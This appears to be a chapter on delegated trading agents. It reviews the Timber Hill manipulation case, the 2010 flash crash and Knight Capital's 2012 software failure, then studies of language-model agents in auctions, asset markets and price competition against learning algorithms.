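On a real exchange, outsiders can rarely tell how much a trader has lost to an opponent that understood how it traded, but a court or regulator occasionally reconstructs an episode almost trade by trade. This happened after Timber Hill's market-making program lost money to two day traders in Oslo, after the American flash crash of 6 May 2010, and after Knight Capital's software cost the broker $460 million in one morning.

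### Two day traders and a market maker

Timber Hill, a subsidiary of the US firm Interactive Brokers, ran a program that traded shares on the Oslo Stock Exchange. The program was a market maker, earning the difference between its buying price and its slightly higher selling price. It raised both prices after someone bought from it and lowered them after someone sold to it. Market makers normally do this because a run of buyers may have information they lack. But Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other, both noticed that in some thinly traded stocks the program moved its prices just as far after a tiny trade as after a large one.

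According to Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), the traders used this by making one fairly large purchase, then several small ones to push the program's prices up, and then selling everything back to the program. In the invented example below, the program will trade up to 1,000 shares at a time and moves both its prices by 0.5 after every trade.

| Trader's action | Cash paid or received | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
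|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| Buys 1,000 shares at 101 | −101,000 | 100.5 | 101.5 |
| Buys 10 shares five times, at 101.5, 102, 102.5, 103 and 103.5 | −5,125 | 103 | 104 |
| Sells 1,000 shares at 103 | +103,000 | 102.5 | 103.5 |
| Sells the other 50 shares at 102.5 | +5,125 | 102 | 103 |

The small purchases break even, and the trader makes 2,000 on the large block. If he had sold the block back without making the small purchases, he would have received 100.5 a share and lost 500. His profit therefore depends entirely on how the program adjusts its prices, and it comes at Timber Hill's expense, so this is exploitation in the strict sense. If a purchase of 10 shares had moved the prices only a hundredth as far as a purchase of 1,000, the five small purchases would have raised the program's buying price from 100.5 to just 100.525, and the trick would have failed.

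The traders could also reverse the method by making a large sale, then several small ones, and then buying the shares back at a lower price. It worked only in thinly traded stocks, and they sometimes lost money. They had to finish within a few minutes, before other people's orders disrupted the sequence.

Both men traded through online brokers against a company that specialized in automated trading, so they had no advantage in computing power. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age.

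The indictment listed 42 occasions for Veiby, between 21 November 2007 and 31 March 2008, and 30 for Larsen, between 9 January and 14 March 2008. Before commissions, Veiby made 243,000 kroner and Larsen 156,442, or a little over 5,000 kroner per occasion. Press figures differ somewhat. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* reported more than 2,200 transactions between November 2007 and March 2008, which is compatible with the indictment at about 30 transactions per occasion. Financial Planning's *Norwegian Day Traders Arrested for Cracking Brokerage Algorithm* gave a similar count but had the trading start in March 2007. Both put the profits at about 250,000 and 160,000 kroner, or roughly $41,000 and $26,000. TradeWinds put the total at only $50,000, which is close to what the trial court confiscated.

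### Why the courts disagreed

Oslo's district court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. It held that their trades had given misleading signals about supply, demand or price and had put prices at an artificial level. The court gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and confiscated 165,000 kroner from him, and gave Larsen a suspended sentence of 90 days and confiscated 105,000 kroner.

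An appeal court acquitted them a year later, partly because it read the law as covering an artificial price only if the price lasted for some time. The Supreme Court rejected that reading because the EU's Court of Justice had recently required no minimum duration in the case of a trader who held a price down for one second. All five Supreme Court judges agreed that Larsen and Veiby's conduct met the legal definition of manipulation, but in May 2012 they upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

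The majority applied an unwritten exception for conduct that a law's wording covers but lawmakers did not mean to punish. Expert witnesses and others in the industry regarded the method as acceptable. The men's trades were real, made openly and too small to do the wider market much harm. Timber Hill had also stopped adjusting its prices in this way, so the men had helped remove an inefficiency. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, added that a firm may reasonably leave a weakness in its program if fixing it would cost more than the losses. She had misgivings about using criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to such a program, but she reached her conclusion with some doubt.

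Judge Tønder, for the minority, saw no legitimate purpose in creating a false price solely to profit from it, and thought the men should have reported the weakness to the financial regulator. He also rejected the argument that they had merely beaten a bad trader. He reasoned that a person who priced shares like this would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program kept trading until the people responsible for it found the fault, so the men could continue for months.

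For someone who delegates trading, the dissent's last point matters more than the verdict. The exchange's surveillance system raised alarms several times from December 2007, and in March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the stocks. The program had no way to connect its losses with its pricing rule. A principal needs somebody to check the agent's results separately for each stock and each kind of opponent, because losses of a few thousand kroner at a time would hardly show in a large firm's total. The principal also cannot count on the courts, though the judgment does not give everyone permission to trick trading programs. In *Robotsaken*, the prosecutor's presentation on the case, Knudsen (2012) stressed that the outcome depended on the particular facts and that new EU rules were on the way.

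### How ordinary programs produced a crash

Timber Hill's program lost to people who had studied it, but programs did far more damage in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 by reacting to one another. The main US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together. According to their summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, with each contract worth a little over $50,000. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Press reports identified the group as Waddell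 & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market.

The group used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the group had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

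A volume target is risky because the same contract can change hands many times. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next (again, the numbers are invented). Fast trading firms buy those 900 and pass them among themselves ten times, which adds 9,000 contracts to the usual 10,000. The program measures a volume of 19,000 and sells 1,710, even though no buyers who want to keep the contracts have arrived.

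Something like this happened on the day of the crash. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold a position for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total, a third of the market's volume. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The price fell 3% in those four minutes.

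Then the fast traders began passing contracts among themselves, which the regulators compared to hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the volume, but their combined position grew by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7%.

The total size of the orders to buy had been shrinking all day. According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, it was about 100,000 contracts in the morning, less than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 when prices hit bottom. The orders closest to the current price stayed fairly stable until late in the day, so a trader who watched only those orders could have missed the decline.

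At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the price started to recover. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and sold the rest as prices rose.

### When everyone withdraws

The E-Mini was recovering, but many individual shares had yet to reach their lowest prices. The programs of firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had paused, as they were designed to do after a sudden price move. When Berman's team asked the firms why they had stayed out of the market, many said they had been unable to tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. They could not trade on wrong data, and did not necessarily want to trade even if the prices were real.

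Each decision made sense for the firm that made it, but together they left some shares with almost no offers to buy except "stub quotes", placeholders at absurd prices that market makers had posted to meet a formal duty to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the United States, was down 23% at one point, and Berman noted that buyers could not find even $25 million to spend at that price. A minute later it was down 36%, its lowest point.

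Some of the people who sold at these prices had delegated just one decision, by leaving stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Such an order protects its owner against a gradual decline, but in a market without buyers it can be filled at almost any price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., so a sale at half the earlier price still stood.

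The evidence that high-frequency traders were to blame for the flash crash is limited. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts together, and the relationship between their trading and price changes stayed the same during the crash. They traded as usual while one seller had 75,000 contracts to sell. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses had made it worse.

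Their usual behavior also did some harm. On the three ordinary days, when these accounts bought more than they sold in a given second, the price tended to rise in the next second and stay higher for the following 20 seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues linked this to sniping old quotes, which is also how the robot that hurt people in Corgnet and colleagues' laboratory market made money.

### How much Navinder Sarao contributed

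Five years after the crash, US authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of helping to cause it by spoofing. The CFTC alleged that his program had kept fake sell orders in the market for more than two hours before prices plunged. In its final order, the CFTC valued these orders at between $170 million and just over $200 million, or 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-Mini market. The program changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day, yet only 81 contracts traded. The CFTC found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders.

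An imbalance like this could have discouraged buyers and led other programs to lower their prices, but the fund's sale was about twenty times as large and it was real. Sarao had also cancelled the program's orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) blamed the state of the market and the disruptive way the fund had sold. According to the summary in *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash.

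The Chicago Mercantile Exchange also contested the regulators' account of the fund's role, Fortune (2016) reported. When a US judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. On this evidence, his orders probably weakened a market that was already fragile, and the fund's program is more likely to have been the trigger.

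Whichever trigger mattered most, a principal could not have found this danger by testing one agent alone. A rule such as "sell in proportion to volume" or "pause if prices look wrong" can work well for years while other traders behave differently, but its results become much worse when many of them react to the same signal at once. An agent that sells for someone should therefore have a price limit as well as a quantity target, even if it sometimes fails to finish the sale as a result.

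### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest brokers in the United States, with about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software made share trades that neither the firm nor its customers wanted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

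The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the program sent small orders until it had bought 500. Knight had stopped using an old function in the program, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

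In July 2012 Knight prepared new software for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new software to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough. From 212 small customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million, about $10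 million for each minute the fault lasted.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring tool gave no automatic warning, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the program sending the orders did not receive this information.

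Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there too.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to add a general safeguard. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to post real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send orders by mistake. When it reviewed its controls under a new SEC rule on market access, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program itself failed. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

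While the fault lasted, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. The SEC found that other traders received better prices in some cases and worse prices in others. When Knight was buying a stock, its price could rise unusually high, which helped sellers and hurt other buyers. A program could profit from an ordinary rule, such as selling when a price rises sharply without news, without identifying Knight or knowing about the missing counter. Even a program as simple as Kaplan's sniper might have done well.

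A principal can therefore lose a great deal even when no opponent has studied the agent. Knight lacked an automatic limit, separate from its trading program, that could stop trading before anyone understood the fault. The flash crash shows the drawback of such limits, since the firms' separate pauses helped to remove buyers from the market. The five-second pause in the E-Mini worked better because it applied to everyone at once, and regulators soon tried similar pauses for individual shares. A single principal can't impose a pause on the whole market, but most principals will lose much less from a missed trade than from an agent that can't stop.

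## Language models in auctions and asset markets first run with people

Repeating the IBM and Bristol experiments with language model agents in place of the people would be the most direct test of whether optimizing algorithms can take advantage of language models in trading. No known experiment has put language models in the same continuous double auction as ZIP, GD or similar robots, or in one with people, although an obscure working paper may have done so.

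Researchers have mostly taken markets designed for people and run them with only language models as participants. They have found patterns in the models' behavior that an opponent could exploit, but have rarely measured how much an opponent would earn by doing so.

### Smith's market with 22 language models

In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which people who knew only their own limit prices traded in a double auction. Prices moved close to the competitive level within a few rounds. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's basic design with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running on the same language model.

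Buyers' and sellers' limit prices both ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25. Supply meets demand at $2.00, with six trades. Five trades can realize the full surplus of $7.50, because the sixth is between a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of $2.00.

Each market lasted five rounds of 300 turns, and each trader could trade once per round. On each turn, the software randomly picked a trader who had not yet traded that round and asked it for an offer. The software rejected any bid that was no higher than the best standing bid. A higher bid became the new standing bid unless it reached the lowest standing ask, in which case it produced a trade at that ask. Sellers faced the same rules in reverse. The prompt gave each agent its limit price, the history of offers and the goal of maximizing profit. It mentioned a cap on orders but didn't give the number.

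The researchers ran the experiment ten times with each of three models. In the table, price dispersion is the typical distance between trade prices and $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Average trades per round | Price dispersion, first round | Price dispersion, last round | Efficiency, first round | Efficiency, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5 to 7 | 11.8% | 3.5% | not reported | not reported |
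| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | 27.6% | 11.7% | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 47% | 67% |

The human figures come from a single session, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, as people did. All three models also did worse than Gode and Sunder's random bidders, whose efficiency was about 99%. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, Jia and Yuan (2024) had already found that older models failed to reach the competitive price in a looser version of the auction.

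GPT-5.4 traded so little because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent instead of closing a deal. Suppose the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50. A seller with a cost of $0.75 could accept the bid and earn $0.75 immediately. A GPT-5.4 seller would typically ask $2.49 instead, which would earn more if a buyer accepted. Closing the gap one cent at a time takes about 100 turns, a third of the round, and more if some turns go to traders who cannot improve on the standing offers without risking a loss.

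Agents using all three models often changed their offers by one cent at a time, but they differed in when they stopped bargaining and accepted. Gemini agents accepted an offer when the gap between bid and ask was about $0.50 on average, while GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap was almost zero. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have let these agents complete more trades. The agents also had no way of knowing at first how little time they had.

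GPT-5.4 mini behaved differently as a buyer than as a seller. More than 90% of its improvements to the best ask were one cent, while nearly 40% of its improvements to the best bid were more than 25 cents. Its average price was $2.33 in the first round and $2.13 in the last, which favored sellers. The supply and demand curves were mirror images, so the advantage to sellers must come from the model. Someone who buys through such an agent could do worse than someone who sells through it, even with identical instructions.

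Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to isolate the effect of model size, so their results do not show that small models trade better than large ones. The agents produced high prices and one-cent undercutting without any clear sign of a collusive scheme. This casts doubt on a common test for collusion, in which some researchers have treated both patterns as signs that language models are colluding.

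### What a robot might earn in this market

Struski and colleagues did not test any robots, but a sniper like Kaplan's would probably face little competition for a good offer from GPT-5.4 agents, since they rarely accept one.

Suppose a sniper with a cost of $0.75 sells one unit per round at $2.00, for a profit of $1.25. In GPT-5.4's worst round, all 22 agents together earned 36% of the available $7.50, or about $2.70. The sniper alone would earn nearly half that amount. It would not be exploiting the buyer, who also profits from the trade and, in a stalled market, might not have traded otherwise.

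The agents' opening offers are more dangerous for their principals. Once one side of the market had made an offer, GPT-5.4 agents on the other side almost always opened at exactly their own limit price. A buyer with a limit of $2.75 would bid $2.75. The sniper could accept immediately and make $2.00, and the buyer would earn nothing instead of the $0.75 it would have earned at the competitive price.

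A belief-based robot such as GD would probably end up accepting standing offers too. In a GPT-5.4 market, it would record many unaccepted offers and very few trades, so it would estimate that a low bid is unlikely to be accepted, while a bid that matches the standing ask is certain to trade. ZIP might do less well, because a ZIP seller lowers its margin when a rival's cheaper offer finds no buyer, which happens constantly in this market.

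A robot would have less to gain among GPT-5.4 mini agents, which left only 9% of the surplus unrealized in the last round. The number of robots would matter too, since *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020) describes experiments in which the ranking of AA, GDX and ZIP changed with the proportion of each in the market. The effect of speed is also unknown. Speed gives no advantage when the software chooses whose turn it is, but on a real exchange a fast program could accept a generous bid before anyone else.

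The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Struski and colleagues have released their software, and a researcher could give robots and language models matching limit prices, as the Bristol team did with robots and people.

### Households trading electricity

The closest substitute is a simulated electricity market in which language models, learning programs and random bidders traded together. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated ten households that needed electricity and ten with spare solar power. The utility sold electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and bought it at 10, so a buyer and a seller could both gain by trading at any price in between.

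This market cleared once a day for 100 days rather than continuously. Each day, every household submitted a price, and the software matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. All matched households traded at the same price, halfway between the lowest matched bid and the highest matched ask.

The language model agents ran on GPT-5 mini and received the utility's two prices and the results of their last ten bids. The second method was a simple bandit learner, which usually repeated the price with the best average result so far and sometimes tried a random one. A third method chose a random price between 10 and 20 cents every time.

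Lotfi and colleagues first gave every household the same method. For about 40 days the language models traded much more electricity than the bandits, because they quoted sensible prices from the start while the bandits were still trying extreme ones. After that, the bandits caught up.

When all the households used language models, the price climbed from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end, which cut a buyer's saving over the utility's price from 6 cents to 2. With bandits, the price settled at about 16.5 cents. Lotfi and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, which they did not test: the selling agents raised their prices because slightly higher ones still found buyers, and the buying agents kept bidding high because a failed trade meant paying the utility 20 cents.

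The paper describes 15 cents as the equilibrium and the higher prices as a departure from it. I find this misleading because every buyer would pay up to 20 cents and every seller would accept 10, so supply meets demand at any price in that range. The rising price changed how the households divided the gains, but the amount of electricity traded stayed high. A household that bought through one of these agents would still have lost two-thirds of its saving, and its opponents were running the same model with the same prompt.

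In a further test, a third of the households used each method. The language models and the bandits did about equally well in completed trades and average surplus. This is mildly reassuring for a principal who uses a language model, but the bandits were simple, nobody had tailored them to the language models, and the averages do not show whether one group gained at another's expense.

Lotfi and colleagues then raised both of the utility's prices by 7 cents without letting the bandits learn further. The bandits fell behind even the random bidders, but the language models did about as well as before. The comparison put the bandits at a disadvantage because they kept the prices they had learned in the old market, while the language models' prompt listed the new prices and the random bidders' range moved with them. A price of 16.5 cents had been good in the old market, but now no seller had any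 reason to accept it. A programmer could largely avoid the problem by having the bandit learn how far between the utility's two prices to bid, instead of a price in cents. The language models have the advantage that they handled the change without anyone having to anticipate it.

### Shares with a known value

In an asset market, traders can resell what they buy, so they may pay more than a share is worth if they expect to resell it for even more. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory market known for producing price bubbles of this kind. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 periods, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After the last period, the experimenters bought back every share for 14.

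A share was worth 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash earned 0.7 per period, the same as the average dividend. People often pay far more. Across 19 markets with human traders, the average price typically differed from 14 by about 21 units. The researchers also ran markets with 20 copies of one language model. The price was typically less than 1 unit away from 14 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, and 4 to 5 units away with Grok-2 or GPT-3.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro undervalued the shares at first, then corrected.

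The six models that Henning and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and not all language models behave as well. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a 20-period version with 14 models. DeepSeek V3 priced the shares almost perfectly, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B were typically more than 10 units away from the correct price of 14. Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the same size, was again very close to that price, so a principal can't safely assume that an agent will trade the same way after an upgrade.

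Across the models, agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue and traded on that expectation, so a trader able to start a trend could profit by selling to them. Mixing two models in one market sometimes kept the price closer to 14, but in other cases the bubble-prone model still drove the price up.

For a principal, it matters more which models make money when different models trade in the same market. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four copies of each of their six models.

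| Model | Average final wealth |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 690 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 688 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 680 |
| GPT-3.5 | 674 |
| GPT-4o | 671 |
| Grok-2 | 669 |

They concluded that there were no extreme winners or losers, but most of this wealth is interest and dividends. An agent that never traded could expect to finish with about 674, so GPT-4o and Grok-2 might have done slightly better by not trading. In markets made up of copies of a single model, GPT-4o had been among the most accurate and Gemini 1.5 Pro the most erratic. Three markets are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that sensible pricing among identical agents is a poor predictor of profits against different ones.

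### A better forecaster among five weaker ones

More recent models give a clearer example of one agent adapting to others. In the market of Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60 and earn more the closer they get. They do not trade. The price in each of 50 periods follows from their forecasts for the next one:

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{average forecast}+3}{1.05}$$

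If all six agents forecast 60, which is what the asset is worth, the price is 60, but if five of them keep forecasting 200, the price is about 171. The agent still forecasting 60 then earns nothing, because forecasts more than 7 units from the price receive no payment.

Saxena and colleagues put one stronger model among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a small model that produces bubbles in markets made up only of its own copies. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both first forecast about 60, as they had among their own copies, and then switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents in its market. GPT-5 Mini earned 320, compared with 406 for the Qwen agents in its market. The models' explanations suggest that Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts, while GPT-5 Mini moved its forecasts more slowly from the asset's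 value towards the trend.

The evidence that this was exploitation, as defined here, is weak, although the paper describes it as successful exploitation of less sophisticated agents. The agents were paid for accuracy and were not competing for the same money, and the Qwen agents earned only about 4% less alongside Gemini 3 Flash than alongside GPT-5 Mini. The experiment shows that a capable model can earn less than the weaker agents around it if it is slow to recognize what they are doing.

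It also shows that a mixture of models can be unpredictable. In another 50 runs, each of the six agents used a different model. About half of the runs had a bubble, though only two of the models reliably produced bubbles on their own. By contrast, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that prices stayed closer to an asset's value as language models replaced traders who placed random orders. Random traders do not learn or follow trends, so they give a language model no reason to abandon its own estimate of that value.

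### Agents that follow instructions into a loss

In the markets described so far, the agents were prompted to maximize their earnings. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) instead gave GPT-4o agents roles in a simulated stock market with an order book, such as value investor, momentum trader (who buys what has been rising) or market maker. The agents stuck to their roles as conditions changed, even when this lost them money. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so this result is also about an earlier model.

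The shares were worth $28. When trading started at $14, the price rose towards that value within 15 rounds, but it stayed well above $28 when trading started at $56. Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents were better at correcting a price that was too low than one that was too high. But two of the eight agents had instructions to be optimistic and none had instructions to be pessimistic, which could explain at least part of the difference.

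An agent that follows instructions closely is easier to supervise, but its behavior is also easier for an opponent to predict and exploit. Lopez-Lira instructs a market maker to place buy orders slightly below the current price and sell orders slightly above it, with a wider gap when prices are volatile. The instructions do not mention the size of the trade that set the current price, so an agent that followed them literally might be misled by the tiny purchases that Larsen and Veiby used against Timber Hill's program. Lopez-Lira's software already includes simple rule-based traders, so a researcher could add one that tries this tactic and measure what it earns.

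## Language models against learning algorithms in price competition

Unlike the auction studies, research on pricing has pitted language models directly against learning algorithms in competition for the same customers. Bichler and colleagues ran the fullest known tests. One of their language model agents took more than 70% of the joint profit from each of four standard learning algorithms. Another agent, using the same model, lost by about the same margin to a different algorithm.

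### The market and the two agents

Two firms sell the same product, and each unit costs them 0.10. In each period, they simultaneously choose one of 21 prices from 0.10 to 0.36, in steps of 0.013. The firm with the lower price sells all 1,000 units, and if the prices are equal, each firm sells 500. Customers will pay up to 0.36, so a monopolist would charge that price and earn 260 per period.

Undercutting stops raising a firm's profit near the bottom of the price list. If both firms charge 0.139, each earns 19.5, and a firm that drops to 0.126 earns 26. If both charge 0.126, each earns 13, and a firm that drops to 0.113 still earns 13. The competitive prices are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes learning algorithms in this kind of market. According to Bichler and colleagues'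 summary of the result, two learners with no swap regret end up earning at most 13 each, or 5% of monopoly profit, while learners with only low external regret can settle at higher prices.

Both language model agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. They differed in their deployment interface, meaning what an agent sees and in what form, how often it acts, and what kind of answer it gives.

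| | Single-price agent | Distribution agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | Every period | Every 25 periods |
| Reads | Its price, the rival's price, its sales and its profit in each of the last 100 periods | Average sales and profit, their spread and their trend for each price it used in the last 75 periods |
| Sees the rival's price | Yes | No |
| Answers with | One price | A probability for each of the 21 prices, from which the software draws a price every period |
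| Main instruction | Put long-run profit first, and explore without undermining profitability | Choose prices that perform well |

Each agent also writes notes that appear in its own next prompt. Neither has information about how customers choose between the firms. The distribution agent needs far fewer calls to the model, only 80 for 2,000 periods.

### How the rival programs choose prices

Four of the rival programs learned only from their own profits. One was Exp3, which favors prices that have earned more, and another was BM-RM, which applies Blum and Mansour's swap-regret method to learners like Exp3. UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", charges the price with the highest value of

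$$\text{average profit so far}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the number of periods so far, $n$ is the number of times UCB has charged that price, and $\alpha$ sets how much it explores. A price that UCB has rarely charged gets a large bonus, so UCB returns to it from time to time. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, turns its own recent prices, sales and profits into a probability for each price. After every 50 periods it adjusts these probabilities towards choices that led to more profit over time.

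The other learners had full information, meaning they could work out what each price would have earned against the rival's. If the rival charged 0.230, for example, they could work out that 0.217 would have earned 117, 0.230 would have earned 65, and any higher price nothing. Regret matching shifts towards prices that would have earned more than the one it has been charging. Weighted fictitious play forecasts the rival's next price from the rival's past prices, with more weight on recent ones, and chooses the best response to that forecast. Coin betting resembles a gambler who stakes more on whatever has been winning, and it has no learning rate to set.

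If a seller charges 0.256 and sells nothing, it would have sold nothing at any higher price either. An ordinary bandit learner such as Exp3 learns only about 0.256, because it treats the 21 prices as unrelated options. A language model with the same sales data can infer that higher prices would also have failed, because it reads the prices as numbers.

### The distribution agent against slow learners

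Over 2,000 periods, the distribution agent took an average of 71% to 72% of joint profit against each of Exp3, BM-RM, PPO and UCB, with ten runs per opponent. It won by charging less than its opponents, with the lower price 57% to 60% of the time in the last 200 periods and the higher price 28% to 38%. Customers paid an average of 0.142 against Exp3 and 0.173 against BM-RM, with PPO and UCB in between. These are the best-supported results in the study because the runs were repeated.

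The agent also had lower regret than the learners. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always charging the best single price against the prices its opponent actually charged. Averaged over the four matchups, the learners' regret was about 17 per period higher than the agent's. Exp3 and BM-RM are designed to keep regret low, but their guarantees apply to much longer runs.

The learners' settings helped the agent. Exp3 chose a random price 30% of the time throughout the run, and BM-RM did so half of the time. A firm that prices at random loses the market to any rival with a moderately low price. The theoretically recommended rate of random pricing for a run of this length is about 14% for Exp3, so a better-tuned version might have lost by less. For BM-RM, the recommended rate is even higher than the one it used, which suggests that the method is too slow for 2,000 periods.

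The agent didn't need a lure like the one Deng and colleagues designed for learners such as Exp3. It undercut programs that were still experimenting, so its lead is little evidence of what would happen once they had settled. It also never faced a full-information learner. A principal can take some comfort from this result if the rivals learn slowly from their own sales, but not if they watch the agent's prices and adjust at once.

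### A short program that behaves like the distribution agent

Bichler and colleagues built a surrogate, a simple algorithm that imitates the distribution agent, and called it downward-biased belief search (DBBS). DBBS numbers the prices from 0 to 20 and gives price $k$ the score

$$S_k = v_k-\beta_{\text{fail}}\,\phi_k-\beta_{\text{loc}}\,(k-m)_+$$

Here $v_k$ is the profit from price $k$ as a share of monopoly profit, with recent results counting most. The term $\phi_k$ measures how often price $k$ has recently sold nothing. The term $m$ is the price used most in the last block of periods, and $(k-m)_+$ is the number of steps by which $k$ is above $m$, or zero if it is not above $m$. The two $\beta$ values set the size of the penalties.

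DBBS then gives each price a weight of $\exp(S_k/\tau)$, where a small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the prices with the best scores. It adds some probability to the four prices just above $m$, so it occasionally tests a higher price. Finally, it mixes the result with the prices it has recently charged, which get between 55% and 60% of the weight.

The agent tends to drift downwards because, under the fitted values, the penalty for moving one step up the list is 0.096, while that step can add at most 0.05 to $v_k$, even if the firm still sells to every customer. The fitted penalty for failed sales is almost zero. When DBBS took the agent's place in 70 games, its average price near the end differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average. For the other simple rules that Bichler and colleagues tried, the difference was 0.033 to 0.074. A firm could probably get much of the distribution agent's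 behavior from a few lines of code, without paying for a language model.

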